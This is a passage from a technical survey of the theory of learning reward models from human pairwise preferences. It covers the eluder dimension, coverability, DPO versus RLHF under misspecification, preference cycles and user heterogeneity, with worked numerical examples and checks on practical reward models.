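The bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear version also grows with training time. It isn't zero even for an exactly linear model, because it compares a penalised model with a linear one that has no penalty. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about long training runs. It also doesn't cover the Bradley-Terry loss.

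*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) assumes linearisation instead of proving it. Its network models how a hidden state changes during an interaction, not the reward.

Developers can test whether their own reward model is close to linear in its weights by multiplying the gradient of the reward difference at the pretrained weights by the change in the weights, and comparing the product with the actual change in the reward difference for each held-out pair. Close agreement would justify treating the gradients as fixed features and using the effective dimension in place of the number of weights, but realizability would still be an assumption.

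## What more is needed when the learner chooses the comparisons?

In the four-response example, greedy selection fails because the data contain only one comparison of a2 with a3. In online RLHF, the learner can request more of these comparisons. This makes most coverage assumptions unnecessary, but the reward class has to meet a new condition, which neural networks can violate badly.

### Optimism instead of coverage

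Many methods for this setting keep the set of all rewards that fit the comparisons so far, as Zhan and colleagues do for fixed data. These methods value each policy by the most favourable reward in the set, rather than the least favourable, and then try the policy with the highest value.

If the set of candidate rewards contains the true reward, the chosen policy's loss is at most the candidates' disagreement about that policy's responses, measured relative to a reference. So either the policy is already close to optimal, or it produces responses on which the candidates disagree, and comparing those responses eliminates some candidates. The data therefore come to cover the responses the learner tries. A guarantee also requires a bound on how long such disagreements can continue.

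Even when the class of candidate rewards is small, the learner may need many comparisons to find a good response. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, of which one has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. There are 1,000 candidate rewards, one for each response that could be the good one, so the log of the class size is only 6.9. Predicting choice probabilities on random pairs is easy, because 99.8% of the pairs are ties. But comparing two responses with reward 0 gives a coin flip, whichever of the other responses is the good one. After 250 comparisons, the learner has tried at most 500 responses, so it has found the good one with probability at most 1/2.

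Osband and Van Roy (2014) make the same point about complexity measures from supervised learning in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*. A class learnable in constant time in supervised learning may take arbitrarily long to learn when the goal is to act well.

### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to measure this difficulty. Fix a tolerance ε. A query x is independent of earlier queries x₁, …, x_k if the class contains two functions f and g with

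√[(f(x₁) − g(x₁))² + … + (f(x_k) − g(x_k))²] ≤ ε, but |f(x) − g(x)| > ε.

In other words, f and g have similar values on all earlier queries but differ at x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every query is independent of the ones before it, using the same tolerance, at least ε, throughout.

For linear functions in the plane, with weights and queries of length at most 1, the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough, because two weight vectors that agree on both to within ε also agree to within ε on any other query. Shorter queries provide less information, so they allow longer sequences. Along the first axis, a new query is independent if its squared length exceeds the sum of all earlier squared lengths. With ε = 0.1, a sequence can start at a length just above 0.05 and roughly double its squared length each time after the second query, which gives ten queries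 before the length exceeds 1. The second axis allows another ten. The eluder dimension is therefore at least 20, and it is at most 68 by the general bound of Osband and Van Roy. With p features, the eluder dimension grows in proportion to p, up to logarithmic factors. In the example with one good response among 1,000, the eluder dimension is 999 at any tolerance below 1.

To turn this into a regret bound, let β bound the squared distance, summed over past queries, between the fitted function and any other function in the confidence set. The squared differences between any two members of the set then sum to at most 4β over the past queries. If two members differ by more than ε on a new query, their squared differences must sum to more than ε² on every group of past queries that the new one depends on. The new query can therefore depend on fewer than 4β/ε² disjoint groups. No sequence longer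 than the eluder dimension D can have every query independent of those before it, so frequent disagreements would create too many such groups. This limits disagreements above ε to at most (4β/ε² + 1)D rounds. Adding up over all tolerances gives a total regret of order √(βDT) after T rounds. Since β is roughly the log of the class size, the regret bound depends on both the class size and the eluder dimension.

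### Two algorithms for general classes

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, apply this argument to preferences. Their class contains functions that give the probability that one response, or one sequence of actions, beats another. In each round, the algorithm

- fits this function to past choices by least squares,
- keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats, after allowing for uncertainty,
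- runs the two remaining policies whose comparison is most uncertain.

For single responses, the total shortfall in win rate over K rounds is of order √(DK log N), where N is the covering number of the class and D is its eluder dimension. If the win probability is linear in p known features, the shortfall is about p√K. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this p√K rate by more than logarithmic factors.

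For the earlier network with a million 16-bit weights, the bound would be uninformative until about 11 trillion comparisons, even if D were no larger than the number of weights. The algorithm is also impractical, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because it has to search over all policies.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) instead places an interface called P2R between people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. When the algorithm needs the reward of a response, P2R estimates how far it is from the reward of a fixed reference response. If all remaining candidate reward functions give roughly the same gap, P2R returns that gap without asking anyone. Otherwise, people compare the two responses m times, and P2R converts the share of wins into a reward gap and drops the candidates that don't fit it.

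The eluder dimension limits how many responses need human judgment, so the number of comparisons doesn't grow with the number of responses the learning algorithm samples. Wang and colleagues contrast this with fitting a complete reward model first, which needs either good existing data or a separate solution to the exploration problem.

The drawback is that m must be very large. With one prompt, ten responses, 1,000 candidate rewards between 0 and 1, and a target loss of 0.1, P2R needs about 9 million comparisons of each pair it selects, or 88 million in total, ignoring constants. Comparing every other response with the reference often enough to estimate each reward gap to within 0.05 takes only about 270,000 comparisons.

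Wang and colleagues also give an optimistic algorithm, P-OMLE, that works with the likelihood directly. It picks the policy and reward with the largest predicted gain over the reference response, collects one comparison, and updates the set of candidates. The number of comparisons it needs grows linearly with D instead of quadratically, and is about 180,000 in the same example, again ignoring constants.

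### What comparisons lose relative to scores

P2R learns reward gaps to a reference response, so the relevant class contains every candidate reward shifted by every possible constant. For a linear reward, the constant is one more feature, and the eluder dimension rises from about p to about p + 1. For a general class with rewards between 0 and H, Wang and colleagues prove that the shifted class has eluder dimension at most 216 H D^1.5/ε at tolerance ε, where D is the dimension of the original class at tolerance ε/2. With H = 1, D = 10 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 68,000.

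The proof sorts the constants into narrow bins and treats all constants in a bin as equal. The number of bins produces the factor H/ε. The small differences within a bin add up over the sequence, so the bins must become narrower as the sequence grows, which produces the extra √D.

A small example shows that the factor 1/ε can occur. It has 99 responses and 99 candidate rewards, both numbered from 1 to 99. Candidate i gives every response a reward of i/100, and gives response i an extra 0.01. Two exact scores always identify the right candidate, because the overall level nearly reveals it, and the eluder dimension is at most 5. Comparisons don't reveal the level, only which response is 0.01 better than the others, so the dimension of the shifted class is at least 98.

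Choosing comparisons cannot make up for an unknown link between rewards and choices. Suppose outcome A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 90.3% of the time. Rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 give these probabilities under the sigmoid, and rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3 give them under another increasing link that Wang and colleagues construct. Suppose also that one action always leads to B, while another leads to A with probability 61% and to C otherwise. The first action has the higher expected reward by 0.024 under the sigmoid rewards, but the second is higher by 0.005 under the other rewards. (The printed example swaps the 61% and 39%, which makes the first action better under both.) Because both sets of rewards give the same choice probabilities, more comparisons of these outcomes cannot show which action is better.

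### Exploring at random

Optimistic methods have to search a confidence set in every round. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, avoid this search by adding noise. For linear rewards, their algorithm draws random weights around the MLE, with more spread in directions the data cover poorly, and follows the policy that is best under those weights. It pairs the resulting response with one from the previous round's policy, and requests a label only if random draws of the reward differ enough in how they compare the two.

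A threshold controls the trade-off between regret and labels. If total regret grows like T^(1−c), for c up to 1/2, the number of labels grows like T^(2c), and a known lower bound rules out a better trade-off. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, a regret of 1,000 requires a million labels, while a regret of about 32,000 requires only 1,000. But the constants are large. With ten features and one step, one term of the regret bound is about 5 billion, although regret cannot exceed 2 per round, or 2 million over a million rounds.

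For nonlinear rewards, Wu and Sun draw the reward from a Bayesian posterior, and their bound holds on average over the prior. They state the bound in terms of the eluder dimension of reward differences, which avoids the conversion above. They also use a version of the dimension that sums absolute differences instead of squares. This version is never larger than the usual one, but it is still 999 in the example with one good response among 1,000.

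### A single ReLU unit can be too complex

A network with one hidden unit can reproduce that example. Let the responses be unit vectors in d dimensions, with an angle of at least 60° between any two. For one of these vectors, v, let the reward of a response x be 2 max(0, v·x − 1/2). The reward is 1 at x = v and 0 at every other response, because v·x is at most 1/2 there. At least (4/3)^(d/2) such vectors fit on the sphere, which is about 1.8 million for d = 100 and more than 10^255 for d = 4,096.

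| Class | Eluder dimension, ignoring logarithms | With 100 features or inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | p | 100 |
| Quadratic | p² | 10,000 |
| Sigmoid of a linear reward gap, b0 = 1 | 5.7p | 570 |
| Sigmoid of a linear reward gap, b0 = 5 | 30 million × p | 3 billion |
| One ReLU unit | at least (4/3)^(d/2) − 1 | 1.8 million |

The first four rows are upper bounds from Osband and Van Roy, and the last is a lower bound. By contrast, the natural logarithm of the ReLU class's covering number is small, at most about 600 in 100 dimensions at accuracy 0.01.

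Better analysis cannot remove the problem, because any method has to try a large share of the responses before it finds the good one. Dong, Yang and Ma proved in 2021 that finding the best action can take exponentially many queries even when the reward is a one-layer neural network observed without noise. In *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, Li, Kamath, Foster and Srebro relate the difficulty to the flat part of the ReLU. If the activation's slope stays away from zero, the eluder dimension of a single unit is at most about p times the squared ratio of the largest slope to the smallest. For p = 100, a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 instead of zero on the flat part therefore has an eluder dimension at most on the order of 10,000.

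These are worst cases. Under the ReLU reward, a nearly right response scores no higher than a bad one, whereas people usually prefer a partly right answer to a bad one. But a theorem that assumes only a network architecture must also hold for such rewards.

### Counting what policies can reach

Another option is coverability, which measures the policy class instead of the reward class. It is the smallest number C such that, for some fixed distribution μ, no policy in the class gives any response more than C times its probability under μ. The learner doesn't need to know μ. For a single prompt, C equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy gives that response.

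Coverability helps because it limits how often a policy can move to new responses. Once the probabilities that earlier policies assigned to a response add up to a substantial amount, the learner has tested that response through comparisons. This leads to regret of order √(CT log N), up to logarithmic factors, with no dependence on the eluder dimension.

Suppose prompts are vectors in 100 dimensions and each has two possible responses. If the reward depends on the prompt through a ReLU unit, the eluder dimension can be in the millions, because its definition lets an adversary pick the prompts. Coverability is at most 2, because it assumes the prompts come from a fixed distribution, so large errors on rare prompts add little to the average error.

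For unrestricted policies over 1,000 responses, C is 1,000, as the search example requires. A KL penalty with weight β lowers it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the factor exp(1/β) limits both how far an optimal policy can move from the reference and the size of C, which is at most 7.4 at β = 0.5. The search problem becomes easy partly because a learner that never finds the good response now loses little. With a uniform reference policy over the 1,000 responses, the best penalised policy gives that response a probability of only 0.7%. At β = 0.1, the limit on C is far above 1,000 and no longer helps.

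Exploratory preference optimization (Xie et al., 2024), the XPO method in the SE-POPO experiments, uses this idea. It adds one term to the DPO loss, and this term moves probability away from responses that the initial model already gives. The number of comparisons needed grows with C and with the log of the number of policies. The guarantee requires the policy class to contain the best policy under the KL penalty. The bound also has a factor exponential in the reward range, which SE-POPO later removed.

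### What the 2026 results still assume

Recent work improves the rates more than it relaxes the conditions on the reward class. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with a general family of penalties and prove that total regret grows like log T, compared with the classical rate of √T. With such a penalty, the best policy changes smoothly with the reward, and near the optimum a reward error of size e lowers the penalised objective by only about e². The proof therefore sums the squared disagreements, which grows much more slowly than the sum of the disagreements themselves.

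The theorem assumes that the reward class is finite and contains the true reward, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Its bound is proportional to a version of the eluder dimension, so the ReLU example remains just as hard. The penalty must also become infinitely steep as a response's probability approaches zero. This condition excludes a pure chi-squared penalty but allows the mixture with KL that χPO uses.

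The constant in the bound is smaller for this mixture than for KL alone, and the simulations are consistent with this. But each bound measures loss under its own penalty, so this doesn't show that the mixture gives a higher true reward. The simulations use linear rewards with 25 dimensions and ten actions, and greedy sampling without a bonus performs competitively. Wu and colleagues attribute its performance to the randomness that the penalty leaves in the policy.

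*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that all labels come from one reward. In each of K rounds, M sources, such as annotators or other models, label the same pair. Each source's choice probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over all rounds. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it is uncertain. Its regret is of order √(K/M) + ω, which is the best possible in general, up to logarithmic factors.

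With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 20, this is about 70, ignoring constants and logarithms. Shi and colleagues also construct a case where a standard optimistic method that treats all labels as unbiased has regret of order ω√K, here about 2,000. Adding sources reduces the noise in the labels but doesn't remove a bias that the sources share.

The result still assumes one ideal reward and a known link function, and the extension beyond linear models again uses covering numbers and eluder dimensions. The budget ω is also restrictive, because a source whose probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on every comparison reaches ω = 500 after 10,000 rounds, and ω grows in proportion to K. The lower bound shows that when ω grows this fast, no method can guarantee that the average loss per round goes to zero, however many comparisons it chooses.

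## What happens when no reward in the class fits the preferences?

Most of the guarantees so far assume realizability. When that assumption fails, the model is misspecified, which can happen in two ways. First, the true reward may exist but lie outside the class, for example because people like answers of medium length and the model is linear in length. A larger network can fix this. Second, there may be no single reward that explains the choices, even with a larger network, because people differ, their pooled choices form a cycle, or the noise doesn't have the Bradley-Terry form.

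### The fit depends on which pairs people compared

Suppose three responses at x = 0, 1 and 2 have true rewards 0, 1 and 0. The reward class is r = θx, so each step to the right changes the reward by θ. The table shows what the MLE converges to as the number of comparisons grows. The excess loss is the average log loss minus the average log loss of the true choice probabilities.

| Pairs compared | Fitted θ | Excess loss | Greedy choice | Loss of true reward |
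|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0 with 1 | 1 | 0 | x = 2 | 1 |
| Three quarters 0 with 1, the rest 1 with 2 | 0.47 | 0.08 | x = 2 | 1 |
| Half of each | 0 | 0.11 | a three-way tie | 0.67 on average |
| Only 1 with 2 | −1 | 0 | x = 0 | 1 |

More comparisons of the same kind make the estimate of θ more precise but don't improve any of these policies. In the first and last rows the fit is perfect, so held-out pairs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error. Pessimism doesn't help either. When people compare only 0 with 1, the confidence set shrinks around θ = 1 and the pessimistic policy picks x = 2, because a linear reward must increase as much from 1 to 2 as it does from 0 to 1.

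Adding x² as a feature solves the problem, since 2x − x² gives exactly the rewards 0, 1 and 0 at x = 0, 1 and 2. Any mixture of the two kinds of pairs then leads to this reward. If people compare only 0 with 1, the reward at x = 2 is undetermined in the richer class. Pessimism then works again, and the policy picks x = 1.

In general, the MLE converges to the reward that minimises the average KL divergence between the true and the predicted choice probabilities, if there is only one such reward. Each pair's weight in this average is proportional to how often people compared it. If the class contains the true reward, the minimum is zero under any weights. Otherwise, the weights affect which pairs the fitted reward predicts poorly.

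The linear error bound still holds if we replace the true weights with the best-fitting ones. At the best fit, the gaps between predicted and true probabilities cancel out in the average gradient, so only label noise remains and the MLE approaches the best fit at the usual rate. For a nonlinear reward, the loss's curvature also includes a term that multiplies these gaps by the reward's Hessian. This term averages out near the true parameters when the model is realizable, but it need not do so at the best fit. It can therefore persist with unlimited data, and the loss may have less curvature at its minimum than the realizable theory assumes.

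### DPO takes its reward class from the policy

DPO scores a response by β log(π/π_ref), so it can learn only rewards that have this form for some policy π in the class. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO with unlimited data finds the best fit among these rewards, weighted by pair frequencies as above.

In the paper's example, responses a1, a2 and a3 have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts as the uniform policy, at θ = 0. Up to a constant, the rewards it can represent are (t, −t, 0) with t = βθ. Since a2 is best, t should be negative, and under a strong KL penalty the ideal value is −0.5.

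| Pairs compared | Fitted t |
|---|---|
| Only a1 with a2 | −0.5 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 |
| Only a2 with a3 | −2 |
| Only a1 with a3 | 1 |

If the other two pairs are equally common, t becomes positive once more than about 65% of the comparisons are between a1 and a3. DPO then makes the best response less likely than it was before training. When almost all comparisons are between a1 and a3 and β = 10, the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.97. This happens even with global coverage, which holds here because no policy can give a response more than 3 times its probability under the uniform reference.

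However, the reversal occurs only with unusual data. If both responses are drawn from the uniform reference policy, as in the paper's general set-up, the frequencies are equal and the sign is right. This is not guaranteed when developers reuse comparisons from another source.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the reward of each training response. The offsets must not change the direction in which RLHF would first move the policy. In the example, this means a1 and a2 must have equal offsets, but a3 can have any offset. The fit is then t = −0.5 whatever the comparison frequencies, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses.

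In practice, AuxDPO replaces this exact constraint with a penalty. A large network can have more weights than there are training responses, so the responses' gradients can be linearly independent. If they are, only zero offsets satisfy the constraint, and a very strong penalty would reduce AuxDPO to DPO.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, before preference training. Training on general preference data raised its accuracy to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The comparison leaves out two-stage RLHF, whose solution AuxDPO is meant to reproduce, so it doesn't show whether AuxDPO's larger gain comes from repairing misspecification.

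### When RLHF does better, and when DPO does

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited data and exact optimisation. They measure a policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty. (This is a different team from the Shi and colleagues who studied biased label sources.)

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Result |
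|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the optimal policy, and RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | Equal if both classes express the same rewards, otherwise either can win |

One construction illustrates the second and third rows. It changes the example with x = 0, 1 and 2 so that the outer responses have reward 1 and the middle one has reward 0. If people compare all pairs equally often, the best linear fit gives all three responses the same reward. When the policy class is based on the same linear scores, DPO therefore stays at the uniform reference policy, with a value of 0.67. RLHF with an unrestricted reward model learns the true reward and moves nearly all probability to one outer response, which gives 0.89 at β = 0.1. If instead the reward model is linear and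 the policy is unrestricted, RLHF stays at 0.67 and DPO reaches 0.96.

Some of the differences in the last row are tiny. In one construction, RLHF does worse than DPO even with the larger reward class, but their values differ by only about 0.000005.

Online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy, can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward and policy classes match and neither is adequate. In one example with three responses, the outer two have rewards 24 and 12, the middle one has reward 0, and the policy can move only a limited distance from uniform. With uniformly sampled pairs, RLHF and ordinary DPO both reach a value of about 15.6, while online DPO reaches 20.3, the best in the class. It does better because, as the policy shifts toward the best response, it rarely samples comparisons between the other two, which had skewed the fit. When both outer rewards are 12, however,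 online DPO stops at the same poor solution as ordinary DPO.

Shi and colleagues expect the second row to be more common than the third, because an optimal language model has to account at every token for all the ways the text might continue, whereas a reward model only scores finished text. But a policy can also be much larger than its reward model, which may make the third row more likely. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion.

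Their experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and took an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. When both were weak, a gap remained between the two methods, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak. The strong reward model was the true reward, so RLHF had no estimation error in that condition, which would not be the case in practice.

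With limited data, RLHF and DPO can also perform differently when the reward and policy classes are both adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d reward weights are nonzero, but the matching policy is not sparse. With n comparisons, RLHF can use a practical sparse estimator whose squared error is at most of order √(k log d/n), while DPO's squared error is at least of order d/n. For d = 4,096 and k = 10, ignoring constants, these bounds favour RLHF only up to about 200,000 comparisons. Beyond that, they don't show which method is better.

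### Choices that form a cycle

Suppose that a1 beats a2, a2 beats a3 and a3 beats a1, each two thirds of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 2/3 requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but for any reward function they add up to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that no scalar reward can fit all three comparisons.

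This can happen even if each person's preferences are consistent. Three equally large groups with the rankings a1 > a2 > a3, a2 > a3 > a1 and a3 > a1 > a2 produce exactly these win rates if each person follows their own ranking.

When people compare all pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. If they never compare a3 with a1, a reward with a gap of 0.69 within each of the other two pairs fits perfectly. This reward predicts that a1 beats a3 80% of the time, although a1 actually loses 67% of the time. Leaving out a different pair would give a different response the highest reward. The fit depends on which pairs people compare, even when the reward class contains every function.

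Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the model's features don't distinguish between responses that people tell apart. The agreement cost arises when no reward fits the win rates that remain after averaging over responses with the same features. Finer features reduce the embedding loss but can expose more cycles. In the example, features that merge a1 and a3 give an embedding loss of 0.057 per pair and no agreement cost. Features that separate all three responses give no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.057.

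They conclude that the finest features can be suboptimal. In their experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Cycles alone can't explain why the loss rises beyond that point. If finer features keep all the information in the coarser ones, as the theory assumes, an unrestricted scoring function can ignore the extra detail, so the lowest achievable loss never rises as features get finer. Any increase must come from other causes, such as limited data, incomplete training or a restricted scoring function. However, the agreement cost at the finest features is a lower bound on the loss that no change of features can remove.

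### One reward for people who differ

Disagreement among users causes errors even when preferences contain no cycles. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want information about a grant for low-income students. Users' incomes affect their choices, but the reward model doesn't receive income as an input.

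Suppose 30% of users have a low income and value the grant information at 1 and other content at 0. The rest value the grant information at 0 and other content at 0.3. The average value is 0.30 for the grant information and 0.21 for other content. If each person chooses by a Bradley-Terry model with these values multiplied by 5, the grant information wins only 43% of comparisons, and the fitted reward ranks it lower. This happens because the sigmoid flattens out, so a preference more than three times as strong has much less than three times the effect on the win rate.

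Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when all pairs are equally common and the reward is unrestricted, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of being preferred to the other responses.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much average utility can be lost in this case. It assumes that every person has utilities between 0 and 1 and compares options according to a Bradley-Terry model with those utilities multiplied by c. It measures the loss by the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method achieves with unlimited data. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a ratio below (c/2)(1 + exp(−c))/(1 − exp(−c)), or about 2.5 at c = 5.

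Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time, comes close to this limit for large c. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case ratio is at least about c, roughly twice the limit, even when the policy may move any distance from the reference. With a KL constraint on that distance, the ratio can grow exponentially in c, and if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, c no longer bounds it. Nash learning doesn't use a scalar reward, but it would also drop the grant information, which loses 57% of comparisons.

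### Noise of another form, and what pairs cannot show

The mildest failure is noise of the wrong form. Suppose each response has one true utility, but the noise is normal instead of logistic. A response with higher utility is then more likely to beat any given opponent, so it also has a higher Borda count. If all pairs are equally common, an unrestricted fit therefore still ranks the responses correctly, but the reward gaps are somewhat off. For example, if a utility gap of 1 gives a win rate of 84%, a gap of 2 gives 97.7% under normal noise, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts 96.6%.

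*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) uses simulations to compare the Bradley-Terry MLE with an estimator that doesn't assume logistic noise. The MLE mostly had less bias than the other estimator when the noise was logistic and more when it wasn't, although its estimates of covariate effects remained unbiased.

Another option is to define a target that doesn't depend on how often people compared each pair. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) takes the log-odds of every pair and finds the scores whose differences are closest to them in squared error, weighting all pairs equally. In the cycle, this gives three equal scores even if people rarely compared one of the pairs. It requires estimating every pair's win rate, which is feasible for a ranking of a few dozen chatbots but not for free text.

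Pairwise data also can't show how people's utilities for different responses are correlated. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) models a person's utilities for n responses as a draw from a joint normal distribution. It proves that, for three or more responses, infinitely many such distributions give the same pairwise win rates. For example, if all the means are equal, each response in a pair is chosen half the time, whatever the correlations are.

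Suppose people choose among two nearly identical red buses and a blue one, and every pair splits them evenly. The Bradley-Terry model then gives all three buses the same reward and predicts that two thirds of people will choose a red bus when all three are available. The true share is about one half, because people who like one red bus also like the other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that asking people for the best of three options, rather than the better of two, identifies the means and correlations of their rewards, up to shifts and scale that never affect a choice.

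Several pairwise choices from one person can serve the same purpose if that person's utilities stay fixed. Someone who prefers the blue bus to each of the two red buses has in effect picked the best of the three. Datasets that pool choices without recording who made them lose this information.

### Does a larger network make realizability harmless?

A larger network is a good remedy for the first failure, but it requires more data or stronger conditions on the reward. Gopalan and colleagues regard DPO as typically misspecified because a network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses. But counting weights doesn't measure the size of the error, because a reward with simple structure can be very close to a class with few parameters.

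Making the network larger cannot fix the second failure, because r(s, a) gives each response a single number for everyone. A large network can even hide the problem. If each response appears in only one comparison, as is common in preference datasets, the data contain no cycles and the network can fit every label.

To find cycles, developers would have to collect repeated labels for all three pairs among three responses. In the example with win rates of 2/3, about 13 labels per pair would put the sum of the estimated gaps two standard errors from zero. This test would miss the grant problem, which involves no cycle. Detecting that problem requires information about the people choosing, such as their income or an identifier that links each person's choices. With this information, each person's reward may be realizable again, but developers have to decide how much weight to give each person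 when rewards conflict.

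## Which conditions do reward models in use satisfy?

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model starts from a pretrained Llama or Qwen3 language model, takes up to 16,000 tokens as input and returns a single score. The final training runs use the Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million comparisons, about 150 times as many as in the Anthropic dialogue dataset. With 10,240 pairs per batch, one pass over the data takes about 2,500 steps.

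Three other recent models also fail to meet the linear theory's requirement that the language features stay fixed. *WorldPM* (2025) trains preference models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) puts a linear output layer on the last token's hidden state and updates every weight in the network. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes one pass over its data with a 9-billion-parameter model and freezes only the part that processes images.

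| Condition | Status in a model of this kind | How developers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded value | Holds for fixed weights, but typical reward gaps are large | Score many pairs |
| Bounded gradient and Hessian | Hold on any bounded set of weights, with constants that may be astronomically large | Only at sampled points |
| Positive smallest eigenvalue | Fails for the whole network | Computable for frozen features |
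| Limited complexity | Fails if we count weights | Held-out comparisons can replace it |
| Coverage | Depends on the policy and the prompts | Label the policy's own responses |
| Realizability | Doubtful, because people disagree and developers filter labels | Repeated labels can refute it, not confirm it |
| Closeness to the NTK regime | Unproven | Compare reward changes with their linear prediction |

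### Smooth functions with very large constants

Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 don't have the kinks that keep ReLU networks from satisfying the smoothness conditions of Zhu and colleagues, because their feed-forward layers use the smooth activation z·sigmoid(z). Its slope stays between −0.10 and 1.10, and its second derivative is at most 0.5 in absolute value. Each layer multiplies this activation by a second linear function of the same input, so its output can grow with the square of the input's length. A normalisation step before the layer limits that length.

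The other components, such as attention, are smooth too. A smooth function and its derivatives are bounded on any closed ball of weights, and a model can accept only finitely many different texts because its input length is limited, so b0, b1 and b2 exist.

The size of reward models in use makes it hard to find useful upper bounds on b1 and b2. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers. If each layer could at most double a small change in its input, the worst-case factor for the whole network would be about 4.3 billion. The true factor may be far smaller, but the theorem requires upper bounds that hold over the whole ball, and measurements don't provide them. One backward pass computes the gradient for one response, and repeated products with the Hessian estimate its largest eigenvalue. These values are for particular weights and texts, so they give only lower bounds on b1 and b2.

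The output layer computes the reward as w·h, where h is the last hidden state and w the output weights, so the gradient with respect to w is h. If h has 4,096 coordinates and a final normalisation sets their root-mean-square value to 1, the gradient has length 64, whereas the worked examples in earlier sections used b1 = 1. Rescaling the output weights can reduce the gradient's length to 1, but it makes the ball 64 times as large in the directions of those weights.

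Once training can also change h, b2 is positive, and the fixed term in the bound of Zhu and colleagues returns.

### How large are the reward gaps?

The final normalisation also limits the reward to 64 times the length of w, but the loss doesn't limit w. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a language model after pretraining, reports scores from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 on three public preference datasets.

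| Dataset | Average score of chosen response | Average score of rejected response | Gap | Win probability at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 | 99.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 | 99.9% |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 | 98.5% |

The differences between rows in the level of the scores mean little, because comparisons within a prompt do not determine that level, but the gaps between scores do matter. Some pair in HelpSteer3 must have a gap of at least the average, 6.65, so 1/gamma is at least 775 and 1/gamma² is at least about 600,000, compared with 91 in the b0 = 1 examples. A bound that contains 1/gamma² therefore requires at least 6,600 times as many comparisons as in those examples.

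The gaps may overstate how certain people are. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the same model matches people's choices 70.6% of the time. If its probabilities were accurate and all its gaps were the same size, each gap would be 0.88. Gaps vary, though, and the benchmark and the table use different datasets. Some of the pairs in the table may also have been in the training data, where gaps tend to be larger.

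Yuan and colleagues bound the reward after training the reward model. They subtract the median score, divide by a measure of spread and apply a sigmoid, then train the policy on the resulting reward, which lies between 0 and 1. This protects policy training from extreme scores, but it doesn't improve gamma, because the Bradley-Terry loss was computed on the raw scores.

### Too many weights to count

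With 26 million comparisons and 8 billion trained weights, the gradient covariance is zero in more than 99% of directions. More data would not make its smallest eigenvalue positive, because the feed-forward layers, like the attention layers, have directions in which the reward is constant. In each feed-forward unit, doubling the weights of the second linear function and halving the outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 of these units, and each contributes one such direction.

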